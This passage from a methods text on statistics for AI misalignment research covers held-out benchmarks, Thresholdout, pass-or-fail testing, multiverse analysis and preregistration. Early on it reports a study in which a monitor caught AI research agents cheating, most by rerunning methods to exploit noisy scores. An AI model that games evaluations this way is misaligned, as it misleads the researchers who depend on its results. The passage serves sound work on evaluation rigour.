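A benchmark can also serve as a hold-out. Anthropic's August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) gave teams of AI agents one alignment failure at a time to fix, such as sycophancy or deception, in a small open model that showed it. The agents proposed training methods, saw the resulting scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried to improve them.

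Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, whose data and name the agents never saw. The researchers blocked access to the data with the operating system's access controls. These benchmarks differed from the others to varying degrees. For power-seeking, the held-out benchmark was a set of other games from a collection the agents were already optimising for. For hallucination, it was a different dataset. For prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model processes), it tested the model as an agent using tools instead of in plain text.

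For all ten failures, the method with the best score on the optimised benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. The researchers then picked the leading method with the highest held-out score for further tests. As they point out, this made the held-out benchmark a validation set, so they used Petri for the final test and did not use its results to select anything. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison.

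The size of an improvement on the optimised benchmarks is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' best score is too high because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy evaluations. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had deliberately exploited this noise by rerunning the same method to get a higher score.

### How a hold-out wears out

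An ordinary held-out panel can provide only one independent test. If the predictor fails and the researcher sees the result, that result may influence the choice of the next predictor, and the panel is no longer independent of the search.

The damage depends on how much each answer reveals. Suppose a colleague holds the outcomes for twelve models and reports each predictor's correlation to two decimal places. There are 201 possible answers from −1.00 to 1.00, and each could lead the researcher to a different second predictor. By the fifth predictor, the researcher has received four answers, which have about 1.6 billion possible combinations.

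With that many possible histories, the earlier rule from Dwork and colleagues gives no guarantee. Real researchers don't react differently to correlations of 0.41 and 0.42, so the actual damage is smaller. But the signs of the correlations alone are enough to build the risk index.

A hold-out lasts longer if you add random noise to its answers or make them less informative. Noise works for large datasets but not for small panels.

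### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, adds noise to the answers. It works as follows:

1. The researcher asks for an average between 0 and 1, such as the share of models for which a predictor correctly says whether the misalignment rate is above 20%.
2. The program calculates this average on the exploratory data and on the held-out data.
3. It compares the difference between the two averages with a threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
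4. If the difference is below the threshold, the program returns the exploratory average. The researcher learns only that the two averages roughly agree.
5. If the difference is above the threshold, the program returns the held-out average with more noise added, and deducts one from a budget of B such answers.
6. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise has to hide the influence of any single held-out unit. With 10,000 units, one unit can change an average by at most 0.0001, so a little noise is enough. A panel of twelve models needs much more noise, because one model can change the average by up to 0.083.

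The guarantee requires the number of held-out units, n, to satisfy two conditions:

n ≥ 2B/(στ) and n ≥ ln(6/β)/τ².

Here σ sets the amount of noise, τ is the error the researcher will tolerate in the held-out average, and β is the permitted probability of a larger error. With n = 12 and β = 0.05, the second condition requires τ to be at least 0.63. A tolerance that large is close to useless for an average that must lie between 0 and 1. With a budget of one, the first condition then requires σ to be at least 0.26.

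At that setting, the noise in the returned average has a standard deviation of 0.37. A useless predictor would be right for about half the models and a good one for perhaps three quarters, a difference of only 0.25, which is smaller than the noise. The noise in the step 3 comparison is even larger, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, while the two averages can differ by at most 1, so mostly chance determines whether the program detects a problem.

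These conditions cover only the gap between the held-out average and the truth. The full theorem also covers the error in the program's answers, and for twenty questions with a tolerance of 0.1 it requires over a million held-out units. Dwork and colleagues say the theoretical settings are not meant for direct use, and in their experiment with 10,000 held-out data points, much less noise than those settings specify was enough to prevent overfitting. But with twelve models, noise weak enough to leave the signal detectable is too weak to hide one model's effect on the answers.

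### The pass-or-fail rule

The Generic Holdout of Nakkiran and Błasiok adds no noise and reveals only whether each predictor passed. In its simplest form, a script holds the outcomes of the held-out panel and follows three rules:

- It accepts at most s predictors, a number fixed in advance.
- For each one it answers only "pass" or "fail", and a predictor passes if its p-value is at or below 0.05/s.
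- It stops for good at the first pass.

The chance that a useless predictor passes is then at most 5%, even if the researcher invents every predictor after hearing that the last one failed. The threshold is the same as in the Bonferroni correction for a fixed list of s predictors.

To prove this, suppose first that the researcher's choices depend only on the exploratory data and the script's answers. The first predictor can't depend on the held-out outcomes, because the script has not answered yet. The researcher submits each later predictor only if all the earlier ones failed, so the previous answers are always all failures and can't affect which predictor the researcher chooses next.

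The exploratory data therefore already determine the whole sequence. Predictor 1 is the researcher's first idea, and predictor s is what they would try after s − 1 failures. Nobody has written this list down, but it is as independent of the held-out outcomes as one written down in advance.

The Bonferroni limit for a fixed list therefore applies, so the chance that any useless predictor on the list would pass is at most s × 0.05/s, or 0.05. If the researcher's ideas also depend on chance events, such as a conversation with a colleague, the argument holds for every possible outcome of those events, so it holds overall.

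The researcher could get the same protection by writing down all s predictors beforehand, but they would then have to guess what they would think of after four failures. With the script, they only need a new idea when the last one has failed.

If the researcher in the running example allows five queries on a held-out panel of twelve models, each predictor must reach a p-value of 0.01. That takes a correlation of about 0.71 in either direction, or 0.66 if the researcher states the direction beforehand. If the researcher sees the actual correlations, none of these thresholds guarantees the same limit on the risk of false discoveries.

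The script has to stop at the first pass because later predictors could otherwise depend on which earlier one passed, which would create more possible histories. The general limit from Nakkiran and Błasiok is s^k times the threshold for each test, where s is the number of queries and k is the number of passes allowed. With five queries, allowing two passes instead of one lowers the threshold for each test from 0.01 to 0.002.

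The rule also fails if the researcher learns more than whether a predictor passed or failed. Hearing that it nearly passed reveals more than that, and a scatter plot reveals far more. The researcher shouldn't chat with the held-out models or read their responses, so the evaluation should run automatically and save the rates to a file that nobody opens. The cap on queries also protects against an AI agent that keeps submitting small variations of a predictor.

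Passing the held-out test doesn't give a reliable estimate of the predictor's strength, because correlations that pass tend to be overestimates. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small hold-out if the researcher wants to publish a p-value, and that hold-out would work equally well for estimating the correlation.

### Inexpensive sources of fresh models

The researcher can test a predictor on public models they have not yet examined, without having to train any models. To avoid picking convenient ones, the researcher should first write down a rule for choosing them, such as every open chat model below ten billion parameters from a given list of developers. Models from the same family still count as less than one independent unit each.

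Using published outcomes can take even less computing. Chen and colleagues have released their benchmark, so a researcher who found the surprise score on a different panel could calculate it for the benchmark's datasets and the open models, then compare the scores with the recorded results. This works only for results the researcher has not already seen. For instance, the paper prints detailed results for GPT-4.1, so a reader who has studied them should leave that model out.

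Fresh runs are easiest to set up with new seeds, because the researcher already has the datasets and code. But, as the last section noted, such runs are a poor test of a predictor found by searching the same datasets.

In the earlier data from Schreiber and Goldstein, results from two seeds of the same model had a correlation of about 0.84. Suppose a dataset's results are equally consistent between seeds, and the surprise score is useless but reached a correlation of 0.60 by luck. If the researcher retrains all twelve models with new seeds, the score's expected correlation with the new rates is about 0.60 × 0.84, or 0.50. A one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold requires a correlation of almost exactly 0.50, so the false discovery would pass about half the time. The pass-or-fail rule would not prevent this, because its proof assumes that the held-out outcomes are independent of the exploratory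 ones.

A simple policy is to test each exploratory finding once, on models that played no part in the search. Before running the test, the researcher writes down the predictor, its expected direction and how it will be tested. If the predictor fails, those models join the exploratory panel, and any revised version needs a test on new models.

Under this policy, a useless predictor has a 5% chance of passing, whether the researcher found it on the first attempt or the hundredth. For the pessimist in the earlier calculation, one significant result on twelve models raised the odds that a predictor is real to 8:20. Passing on twelve fresh models would then raise them to 64:20, or a probability of 76%.

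The policy controls the error rate for each finding, not for a whole project. If a researcher runs a separate fresh test on each of ten useless findings, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The researcher should report all ten tests or divide the 5% error rate among them.

### Reusing the same tasks

Testing on new models doesn't fix problems in the tasks themselves. Suppose the judge model tends to rate long answers as misaligned, and the surprise score is higher for datasets with long answers. The score will then predict the measured misalignment rate on every new panel, even with new datasets and model families, without predicting misalignment itself. The correlation is real, but it comes from answer length.

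The forecasting benchmark has a similar limitation, because Chen and colleagues used the same 16 failure modes, with the same 200 questions for each, in both training and testing. If answers to some questions are unusually easy to push towards the misaligned option, the forecaster could learn which failure modes contain those questions and score better on the test as a result. They suggest withholding some failure modes from training entirely in future work.

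Researchers can also hold out part of the measurement, a partial remedy that needs no extra training. Before the search begins, they set aside a second set of questions and a second judge, and use them only on the held-out models. The Anthropic study went further by ending with open conversations, which shared neither format nor scenarios with the benchmarks the agents had optimised.

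## Multiverse reporting

A predictor can pass a test on new models and still depend on how the researcher scored the answers or which models they left out. In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers reveal this dependence by running and reporting every defensible version of the analysis. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed this method as a response to forking paths.

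Steegen and colleagues applied multiverse analysis to two published studies of whether women's religious and political views change with fertility over the menstrual cycle. The first study reported that fertility affected religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). That result depended on five choices, such as which days count as fertile and whether a woman "dating or involved with only one partner" counts as single. Steegen and colleagues took alternatives from the same researchers' other papers where they could, which gave 120 versions of the analysis, and only seven of these produced a significant result.

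In the second study, 88 of 210 versions of the religiosity test were significant. Most versions that counted the ambiguous group as being in a relationship were not significant. Steegen and colleagues suggest asking a clearer question about relationships, which would remove that choice from future studies.

### Building the grid

A *specification* is one complete set of analysis choices, and the grid contains every valid specification. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) include a specification if it fits the theory, is likely to be statistically valid, and is not redundant with another.

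*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, calls an analysis defensible if a researcher could justify it to reviewers as the only analysis in the paper. It adds that two defensible analyses may still answer different questions. For example, a misalignment rate from open-ended questions and a score on a discrimination test are both reasonable outcomes, but they measure different behaviours. A researcher should put them in separate grids, because a disagreement between them would not show that either result is fragile.

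Some combinations also need to be removed. For example, the rule for a score of exactly 30 does not affect the averaged judge scores that Gupta, Nutter and colleagues used, so the grid should include the averaged score only once. This leaves 24 of the 32 possible misalignment rates in the section on forking paths.

### A grid for the twelve models

The running example needs only a small grid of eight specifications, which come from three choices. The researcher can count a score of exactly 30 as misaligned or not, keep model I or drop it for incoherence, and use the ordinary correlation or the rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in the order.

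Suppose that counting scores of 30 raises the rates for models A to L by 2 to 9 percentage points, to 20, 27, 12, 22, 11, 32, 30, 36, 18, 29, 37 and 26%. These figures are also invented.

| Score of exactly 30 | Model I | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not misaligned | Kept | 0.60 (p = 0.04) | 0.64 (p = 0.03) |
| Not misaligned | Dropped | 0.67 (p = 0.025) | 0.73 (p = 0.01) |
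| Misaligned | Kept | 0.45 (p = 0.14) | 0.45 (p = 0.14) |
| Misaligned | Dropped | 0.52 (p = 0.10) | 0.58 (p = 0.06) |

All eight correlations are positive, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on these choices, but its statistical significance depends entirely on the scoring rule. A researcher who reported only the first row, or a critic who reported only the third, would have hidden that dependence.

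Researchers should find out which scoring rule is better, for instance by having people read the answers that scored exactly 30. If most of those answers are harmless, the first two rows deserve more weight. If nobody can tell, the paper should report that the evidence depends on an arbitrary cutoff.

### The specification curve

A table works for eight specifications, but a thousand are easier to read in a *specification curve*, a graph with two panels. The upper panel shows the estimates from all specifications, sorted from lowest to highest. Below each estimate, marks in the lower panel show which options produced it. If the marks for one option cluster at one end, that choice strongly influences the result.

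Simonsohn and colleagues drew a specification curve for a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified 1,728 reasonable specifications. Nearly all the estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 were significant.

The specifications all use the same storms, so the researcher can't judge these counts as if they came from separate experiments. Simonsohn and colleagues instead shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and reran all 1,728 specifications each time. In 425 of the shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the p-value for the whole curve was 0.85.

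The same method supported a field experiment's finding that fictitious job applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls from employers. The difference was significant in 85 of 90 specifications, and the p-value for the curve was below 0.002.

This test extends the shuffled-outcome test from the section on fixed lists to many analyses of one predictor, such as the eight correlations for the twelve models.

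### Earlier findings on circuits

Interpretability researchers often publish one circuit, found using one set of analysis choices. The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit performs *indirect object identification*. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary".

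Researchers test a circuit's *faithfulness* by disabling the rest of the model and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right name remains. The original test gave 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit with other methods. They disabled either whole components or single connections, replaced the activations with averages or with values from another prompt, and did so at every word or only at selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% (a stronger preference than the full model has) and others below 0% (a preference for the wrong name). The seven earlier studies they reviewed had each used a different method.

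Miller and colleagues argue that some of these methods test the circuit on a different task. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to compute that too. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences preserves this information, so the circuit only has to determine the right name.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits themselves change. They compared circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When they redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset, the average index was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Circuits varied more in the two models with about a billion parameters than in GPT-2 small.

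Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. On a task about comparing years, two variants of the method produced circuits that overlapped by less than 0.1 with the most typical circuit, even though all three had almost the same error rate. A low error rate therefore doesn't show that a circuit is the only explanation. Méloux and colleagues recommend redrawing the prompts at least 100 times and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8.

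Such differences can produce papers that contradict each other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct but that their methods were too different to compare.

### A multiverse of 15,840 circuit analyses

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (August 2026) asked whether two competent analysts who studied the same model with the same software would file compatible explanations.

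Mahale used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and varied seven choices:

- the formula for scoring connections
- the method for disabling components
- the altered prompts used for comparison
- the measure of a circuit's performance
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts.

Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale fixed the plan of 18,480 specifications before the main run. One scoring formula crashed, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

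A program turned each circuit into a short statement about where it lay (mainly in early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed). This gave nine possible statements. The *flip rate* is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

Here N is the number of specifications, n_c is the number that lead to statement c, and the sum covers all the statements.

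In the grid for the twelve models, for example, four specifications lead to the statement "significant" and four to "not significant", so the flip rate is 1 − (4 × 3 + 4 × 3)/(8 × 7), or 57%. The rate would fall to zero if everyone used the same scoring rule, but it would rise to 67% if everyone instead agreed on whether to keep model I, because 8 of the 12 remaining pairs would still differ.

The flip rate in Mahale's study was 73.2%, and the maximum, reached when nine statements are equally common, is about 89%. The most common statement, from 41% of the specifications, was that the circuit is distributed and in the early layers. The next, from 28%, was that it is sparse and in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

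Standardising the performance measure, the choice that mattered most, still left a flip rate of 59.4%. Standardising any other single choice left at least 70%. The seed made almost no difference, so repeating the analysis with new seeds would have made the results look more stable than they were.

The circuits might still have been different descriptions of one mechanism, so Mahale compared which examples each pair of circuits got right. They agreed on 60% of the examples, but two circuits with the same accuracies and unrelated errors would have agreed almost as often. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this expected agreement, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.015, so the circuits were not interchangeable.

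### Why the random comparison reverses

Mahale also used a random baseline, replacing each circuit with the same number of randomly chosen connections. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones had a lower flip rate than the random ones. Over the whole grid, the random circuits had the lower rate, which on its own would seem to suggest that searching for circuits was worse than choosing connections at random.

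| Connections in each circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, real circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |
| All sizes mixed together | 7,561 | 73% | 68% |
| Only pairs of equal size | 7,561 | 27% | 42% |

The model has 156 components. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections includes all of them, so it always leads to the same statement. About 45% of the specifications had circuits that large. This lowers the overall flip rate for random circuits but doesn't make them informative.

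The equal-size comparison is fairer, but more than half of its pairs are circuits with ten connections, the smallest size, and more than a third are circuits with 10,000, the largest. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, the real circuits were less stable than the random ones. The result supports Mahale's conclusion that real circuits contain some information, but their advantage comes from circuits with 200 connections or fewer.

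### Limits of the circuit study

Mahale states that the study covers one model and one task and provides no evidence about larger models. A planned replication on Pythia-160m had not yet been run at the time of the August paper.

The surviving specifications are also unbalanced across performance measures. The threshold rejected 78% of the specifications that used one measure and only 0.3% of those that used another, so the second measure accounts for 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%.

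Circuit size is also a problem because it is both a result of the analysis and part of the statement. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell from 73% to 27.1%. This is a much weaker result, though still above the 20% limit set in advance.

Some specifications may also have been indefensible. The smallest circuits were right on only about half of the examples, and a careful analyst might not accept such a circuit as an explanation. A third of the claims came from circuits with ten connections.

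The flip rate is not necessarily a lower bound, although Mahale calls it one because the software lacks some methods that other researchers use. If those methods usually led to the most common statement, adding them would reduce the flip rate.

### What a multiverse cannot correct

A multiverse analysis shows how a result depends on the choices in the grid, but it doesn't correct for the search that found the predictor. Suppose the surprise score is useless and was chosen because it did best of seven predictors. The two sets of misalignment rates in the example have a correlation of 0.97, so a predictor that fits one set by luck will usually fit the other fairly well. All eight correlations could easily be positive because of the same chance fit.

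The test of the whole specification curve has the same limitation if it includes only the winning predictor. Correcting for the search requires including all seven predictors in every shuffle. Even then, a predictor designed around earlier misses needs to be tested on new models.

Running more specifications also doesn't add models to the sample. Treating eight analyses of twelve models as eight experiments would be pseudoreplication, which Short and colleagues warn against. The ordinary correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.87. This is much wider than the range of 0.45 to 0.73 across the grid, so the small number of models creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. Likewise, Mahale's narrow interval for the flip rate, 72.5% to 73.8%, applies only to the grid in that study and doesn't predict the result for another model.

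The share of significant specifications is easy to manipulate without adding any information about the predictor. Leaving out the rule that counts scores of 30 as misaligned would make every specification in the example significant. A critic could instead add cutoffs that count scores up to 31 and up to 32. If the judge rarely gives those scores, the new rates would be almost identical to the rates that include 30, and the share of significant specifications would fall from 50% to 25%.

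### Criticisms and replies

Researchers often disagree about which analyses belong in the grid. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe a dispute over digital technology and teenagers' well-being. One group drew a specification curve from three datasets and concluded that any association was small. Another group objected to some of the first group's choices, drew its own curve from the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

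Simonsohn and colleagues accept that different experts will build different grids, but argue that a curve at least shows whether a disagreement comes from what the experts consider valid or from the few results they chose to report. They also argue that secretly selecting a whole family of analyses is harder than secretly selecting one. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes collecting the options from many people to make the choice more objective. Short and colleagues recommend fixing the grid in advance and documenting every excluded combination.

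A more basic objection is that a grid can mix different research questions. Rohrer and colleagues cite a critic who reanalyzed a large multiverse in political science. Once the critic chose one precise question, many of the original models were no longer justified, and those had produced much of the variation.

This objection applies in part to Mahale's study, because Miller and colleagues argue that the method for disabling components helps define the task. But the flip rate was still 70% when that method was held fixed, so differences in the method explain little of the instability.

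Readers may also mistake the most frequent result for the most probable one. Short and colleagues recommend a *possibilistic* reading, in which every defensible specification gives a possible answer and the number of specifications that agree doesn't show how probable that answer is. For the twelve models, four significant results out of eight don't mean that the surprise score has a 50% chance of being a real predictor. Rohrer and colleagues note that this reading is unattractive in practice, because a single specification with a different result is enough to leave the question open.

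Gelman, who helped introduce multiverse analysis, and his co-authors now recommend it mainly for reflection and criticism. They still think it is valuable but warn against relying on it to settle a question, partly because hundreds of results can look more convincing than they are. For a small panel, this suggests publishing the full grid of results in addition to the main test.

### What a small project can afford

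Most of the analyses in a fine-tuning study's grid need no new training. If the researcher has saved every answer and every judge score, they can change the cutoff, drop models or switch to a rank correlation in seconds. If they have also saved the judge's probabilities, they can compute averaged scores. Mahale's analysis of the stored circuits ran without a graphics card, although finding the circuits required more computing.

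Other options need some computing but no training. A second judge can score the existing answers, which takes 12,000 more judgements if each of the twelve models gave 1,000 answers. New questions require new answers from the saved models. To compare checkpoints, the researcher has to save them during training, but LoRA checkpoints are small.

Varying the training choices takes far more compute. Two learning rates and two training lengths make four recipes, so applying all of them to twelve datasets would take 48 runs instead of 12. A smaller check is to retrain two or three models with a different learning rate and compare the changes in their misalignment rates with the changes between seeds. This can reveal a serious dependence on the recipe, but not whether the predictor would still work across the whole panel.

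## Preregistration

Unlike a multiverse analysis, which reports every defensible version of a test, preregistration commits the researcher to one version, or to a stated set of versions, so that the results cannot influence the choice. Before seeing the outcomes, the researcher writes down the hypothesis, the measures and the decision rule in a time-stamped record, then follows this plan and reports any departures. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces the modern practice to parapsychology, where a journal editor introduced it in the 1970s. Preregistration is now common in medicine, psychology and economics.

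A *registered report* is a paper that a journal reviews in two steps. Reviewers judge the plan before data collection begins. If they approve it, the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they turn out to be.

Preregistration guards against forking paths and undisclosed searches. If the plan specifies the test completely, the data can't influence the choice of test, and a useless predictor's chance of passing stays at 5%. A registered report also guards against *publication bias*, which arises when journals prefer positive results and researchers leave negative ones unpublished.

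Publication bias can mislead readers even if every study is preregistered. Suppose fifty groups each preregister and test a predictor with a true correlation of 0.3 on a panel of twelve models. About eight of them will get a significant result, and significant results from such small panels exaggerate weak effects. If only those eight papers appear, readers will see a consistent finding, with an average correlation more than twice the true value. If journals published all fifty, the average would be close to 0.3.

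Neither practice adds models to a panel or makes a judge model more accurate. A researcher who registers twenty predictors still has to correct for twenty tests.

### Registering after the outcomes are known

Suppose the researcher in the running example looks at the results for models A to L, registers the surprise score as a predictor, and then tests it on the same twelve models. The registered plan provides no protection, because the researcher already knew the score would pass.

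Registering a predictor that nobody has calculated yet doesn't help either if the researcher already knows the misalignment rates. Nobody had yet calculated the score adjusted for disclaimers, but the researcher had designed it to fit models C, E and I. A plan made after the search therefore guards against false discoveries only if the test uses new models, so each exploratory finding needs one such test.

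A researcher who has already seen the data can register a hypothesis that is known to fit it. Søgaard and colleagues give the example of the Greek physician Hippocrates, who is studying ten soldiers with brain injuries. He could examine all ten, register the hypothesis that fits, and then test it on the same soldiers. In their paper, a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one suggests registering before data collection. The other objects that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and few papers on language processing introduce new data. The first replies that more new test sets would be a good thing. For a panel of fine-tuned models, collecting new data means paying for more training runs.

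Researchers can check their data for missing values and look at the range of each feature before they register a plan, but they have to register it before relating features to outcomes. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction. In the running example, the researcher can calculate the surprise scores of twelve new datasets and discard one with broken formatting, as long as nobody has trained a model on any of them.

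### Choices in experiments on AI agents

A plan prevents forking paths only for the choices it covers. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026, International Conference on Machine Learning) lists 31 choices for a plan to cover. It covers experiments that use language models as participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas, but most of the list also applies to measuring misalignment.

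| Stage | Examples of choices a researcher could adjust after seeing results |
|---|---|
| Choosing the agent | Model family, version, randomness of the output, limit on tokens |
| Setting up its environment | Memory, tools, number of agents |
| Writing prompts | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions |
| Designing the experiment | Tasks, scenarios, number of samples |
| Processing responses | Parsing rules, refusals, repeated attempts |
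| Analysing | Outcome measure, statistical test, exclusions |
| Reporting | Which models, prompts and pilot studies to mention |

How to count refusals is easy to overlook. If 200 of a model's 1,000 answers are misaligned and another 200 are refusals, its misalignment rate is 20% if the total includes refusals and 25% if it doesn't.

To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for *anchoring*, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has just seen. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 specifications. On Vaccaro's index, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

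A researcher could therefore report strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect. They could even pick three models from different families that all showed the effect and present them as a robustness check.

But the range exaggerates the role of arbitrary choices. A model may really anchor on one question and not on another, and averaging over questions would be more informative than treating each as an alternative analysis. The highest and lowest of 2,430 noisy estimates will also be far apart even if the true effect is constant. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor. The simulation shows what selective reporting could achieve, but not how often researchers report selectively.

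Vaccaro's proposed template has fields for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the judge model and its instructions, the treatment of refusals, the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule. For a planned robustness check, researchers list every model and prompt in advance and report them all. They can also register conditional rules, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%.

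The template also requires researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot runs, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. In the running example, the researcher would disclose that six other predictors had failed before the surprise score fit. A test on new models is valid regardless of this history, but readers need the history to judge how promising the surprise score was before that test.

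### Objections and replies

Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt the benefit of preregistration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". They think it suits traditional experiments, where high costs already discourage people from trying many versions. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions without the paper showing it. Registries for systematic reviews exist for the same reason, although reanalysing published studies costs almost nothing.

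Horton and colleagues have a point when a sceptic can also repeat the experiment for a dollar. But with a panel of fine-tuned models, testing another predictor against saved results requires no new training, while checking the best one takes a dozen training runs, so errors are much easier to make than to find.

A researcher can also abuse preregistration by trying many versions of a study and then registering only the one that worked. Vaccaro recommends disclosing pilot runs but admits that dishonest researchers can always lie. For predictors of misalignment, exploring first is harmless if the registered test uses new models. A researcher could still cheat by secretly training and evaluating the new models before registering the plan.

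Some researchers worry that preregistration would stifle exploration, since many important findings about AI models were surprises. Vaccaro replies that researchers can report any surprise as long as they label it exploratory, and that a surprise is more convincing after a registered follow-up confirms it. Søgaard and colleagues worry that if registered studies are easier to publish, supervisors may steer students towards safe hypotheses. Their example is a study of how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages, where the researchers could hardly have foreseen which properties of the languages would matter. This risk is small for a panel study that registers only its final test, because the search that produced the predictor remains unrestricted.

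Sharing code is only a partial substitute for preregistration. Others can use the published code to repeat the final analysis, but they can't see from it which analyses the researcher tried and dropped.

Any single registered specification is somewhat arbitrary, so Vaccaro suggests registering a whole multiverse of specifications and a rule for combining their results. For the eight specifications in the last section, the rule could be that the surprise score passes only if all eight correlations are positive and a shuffled-outcome test on their average is significant.

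### The debate in language-processing research

In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed that researchers in natural language processing register their studies and have the plans peer-reviewed, mainly to make negative results easier to publish. Søgaard and colleagues responded by discussing both sides, but they concentrated on possible harms because they think the earlier paper had covered the benefits well.

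They argue that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. A researcher can show that a technique can improve a model by finding one setting in which it works, but showing that it doesn't help would require ruling out every reasonable setting. Reviewing plans in advance removes any prejudice against negative results but doesn't make them easier to obtain.

Søgaard and colleagues also suggest that a public plan could make people more attached to their hypothesis and more inclined to interpret ambiguous results in its favour. Public plans might also let a group claim an idea without doing the work, which could discourage others from pursuing it. They offer arguments for these plausible concerns but no measurements.

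They conclude that venues should require preregistration only for confirmatory research where a false positive would do serious harm, such as work on medical or legal decision systems. They think other errors in the field are tolerable because researchers can quickly repeat experiments and correct them. By this standard, a predictor that only suggests the next experiment wouldn't need preregistration, but one that a company uses to decide whether a dataset is safe for fine-tuning probably would, because a false discovery could let harmful data through.

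### Plans for predictive modelling

Another objection is that preregistration was designed for hypothesis tests, while much machine-learning research only measures how accurately a model predicts something. Researchers who do this work already protect themselves by using a test set only once. Vaccaro points out that a preregistered plan can specify an accuracy measure or the size of an error just as well as a p-value.

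Hofman and colleagues explain why a test set is not enough. In earlier work, some of them tried to predict how often people would repost a social media message. They could predict whether a message would reach at least ten reposts with close to 100% accuracy, mainly because very few messages do. When they predicted the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both versions during development could publish only the first as a success, and its accuracy would still be close to 100% on an untouched test set.

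The same contrast can appear in the running example's twelve models. The surprise score explains 36% of the variation in misalignment rates, but a rule that predicts a rate above 20% whenever the score is above 1.05 is right for 11 of the 12 models (92%).

Hofman and colleagues propose a preregistration template with two phases. Before training any model, the researcher records the question, the outcome, the features, how the data will be split, the accuracy measure and the methods for comparison. The researcher registers again after choosing a final model and before opening the test set. Hofman and colleagues interviewed machine-learning researchers who tried the template on a practice problem, and found that several might have produced biased estimates of accuracy without it. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the study was qualitative and had no control group.

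### Published predictions and their results

Several papers from 2026 list every registered prediction with its result. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) studied prompt optimisation, in which a program rewrites an instruction until a model performs a task more accurately. They asked whether the reported gains for the worst-served group, such as comments in one language, are larger than picking the best of many prompts would produce by chance. After an initial study they ran five more, and before collecting each set of data they recorded their predictions and how they would score them. Of their 18 predictions, five held, nine failed and four held in part.

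One failed prediction shows why the criterion has to be fixed beforehand. Marchenko and Somov predicted that the best gain on a test of toxic comments in six languages would be at most 3.1 percentage points, the most they estimated in advance that chance could produce. The gain was 3.4 points, so they scored the prediction as failed. The same limit calculated from the finished data was 4.4 points, and by that limit the prediction would have succeeded.

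Another prediction failed because of a flaw in the plan. The researchers had predicted that simply making the model stricter or more lenient would gain less than 1.5 points. But the planned calculation also included the optimised prompts, so it was bound to return the gain of the best one, 3.8 points. Without those prompts, the gain was 1.2 points. They published both figures and kept the verdict of "failed".

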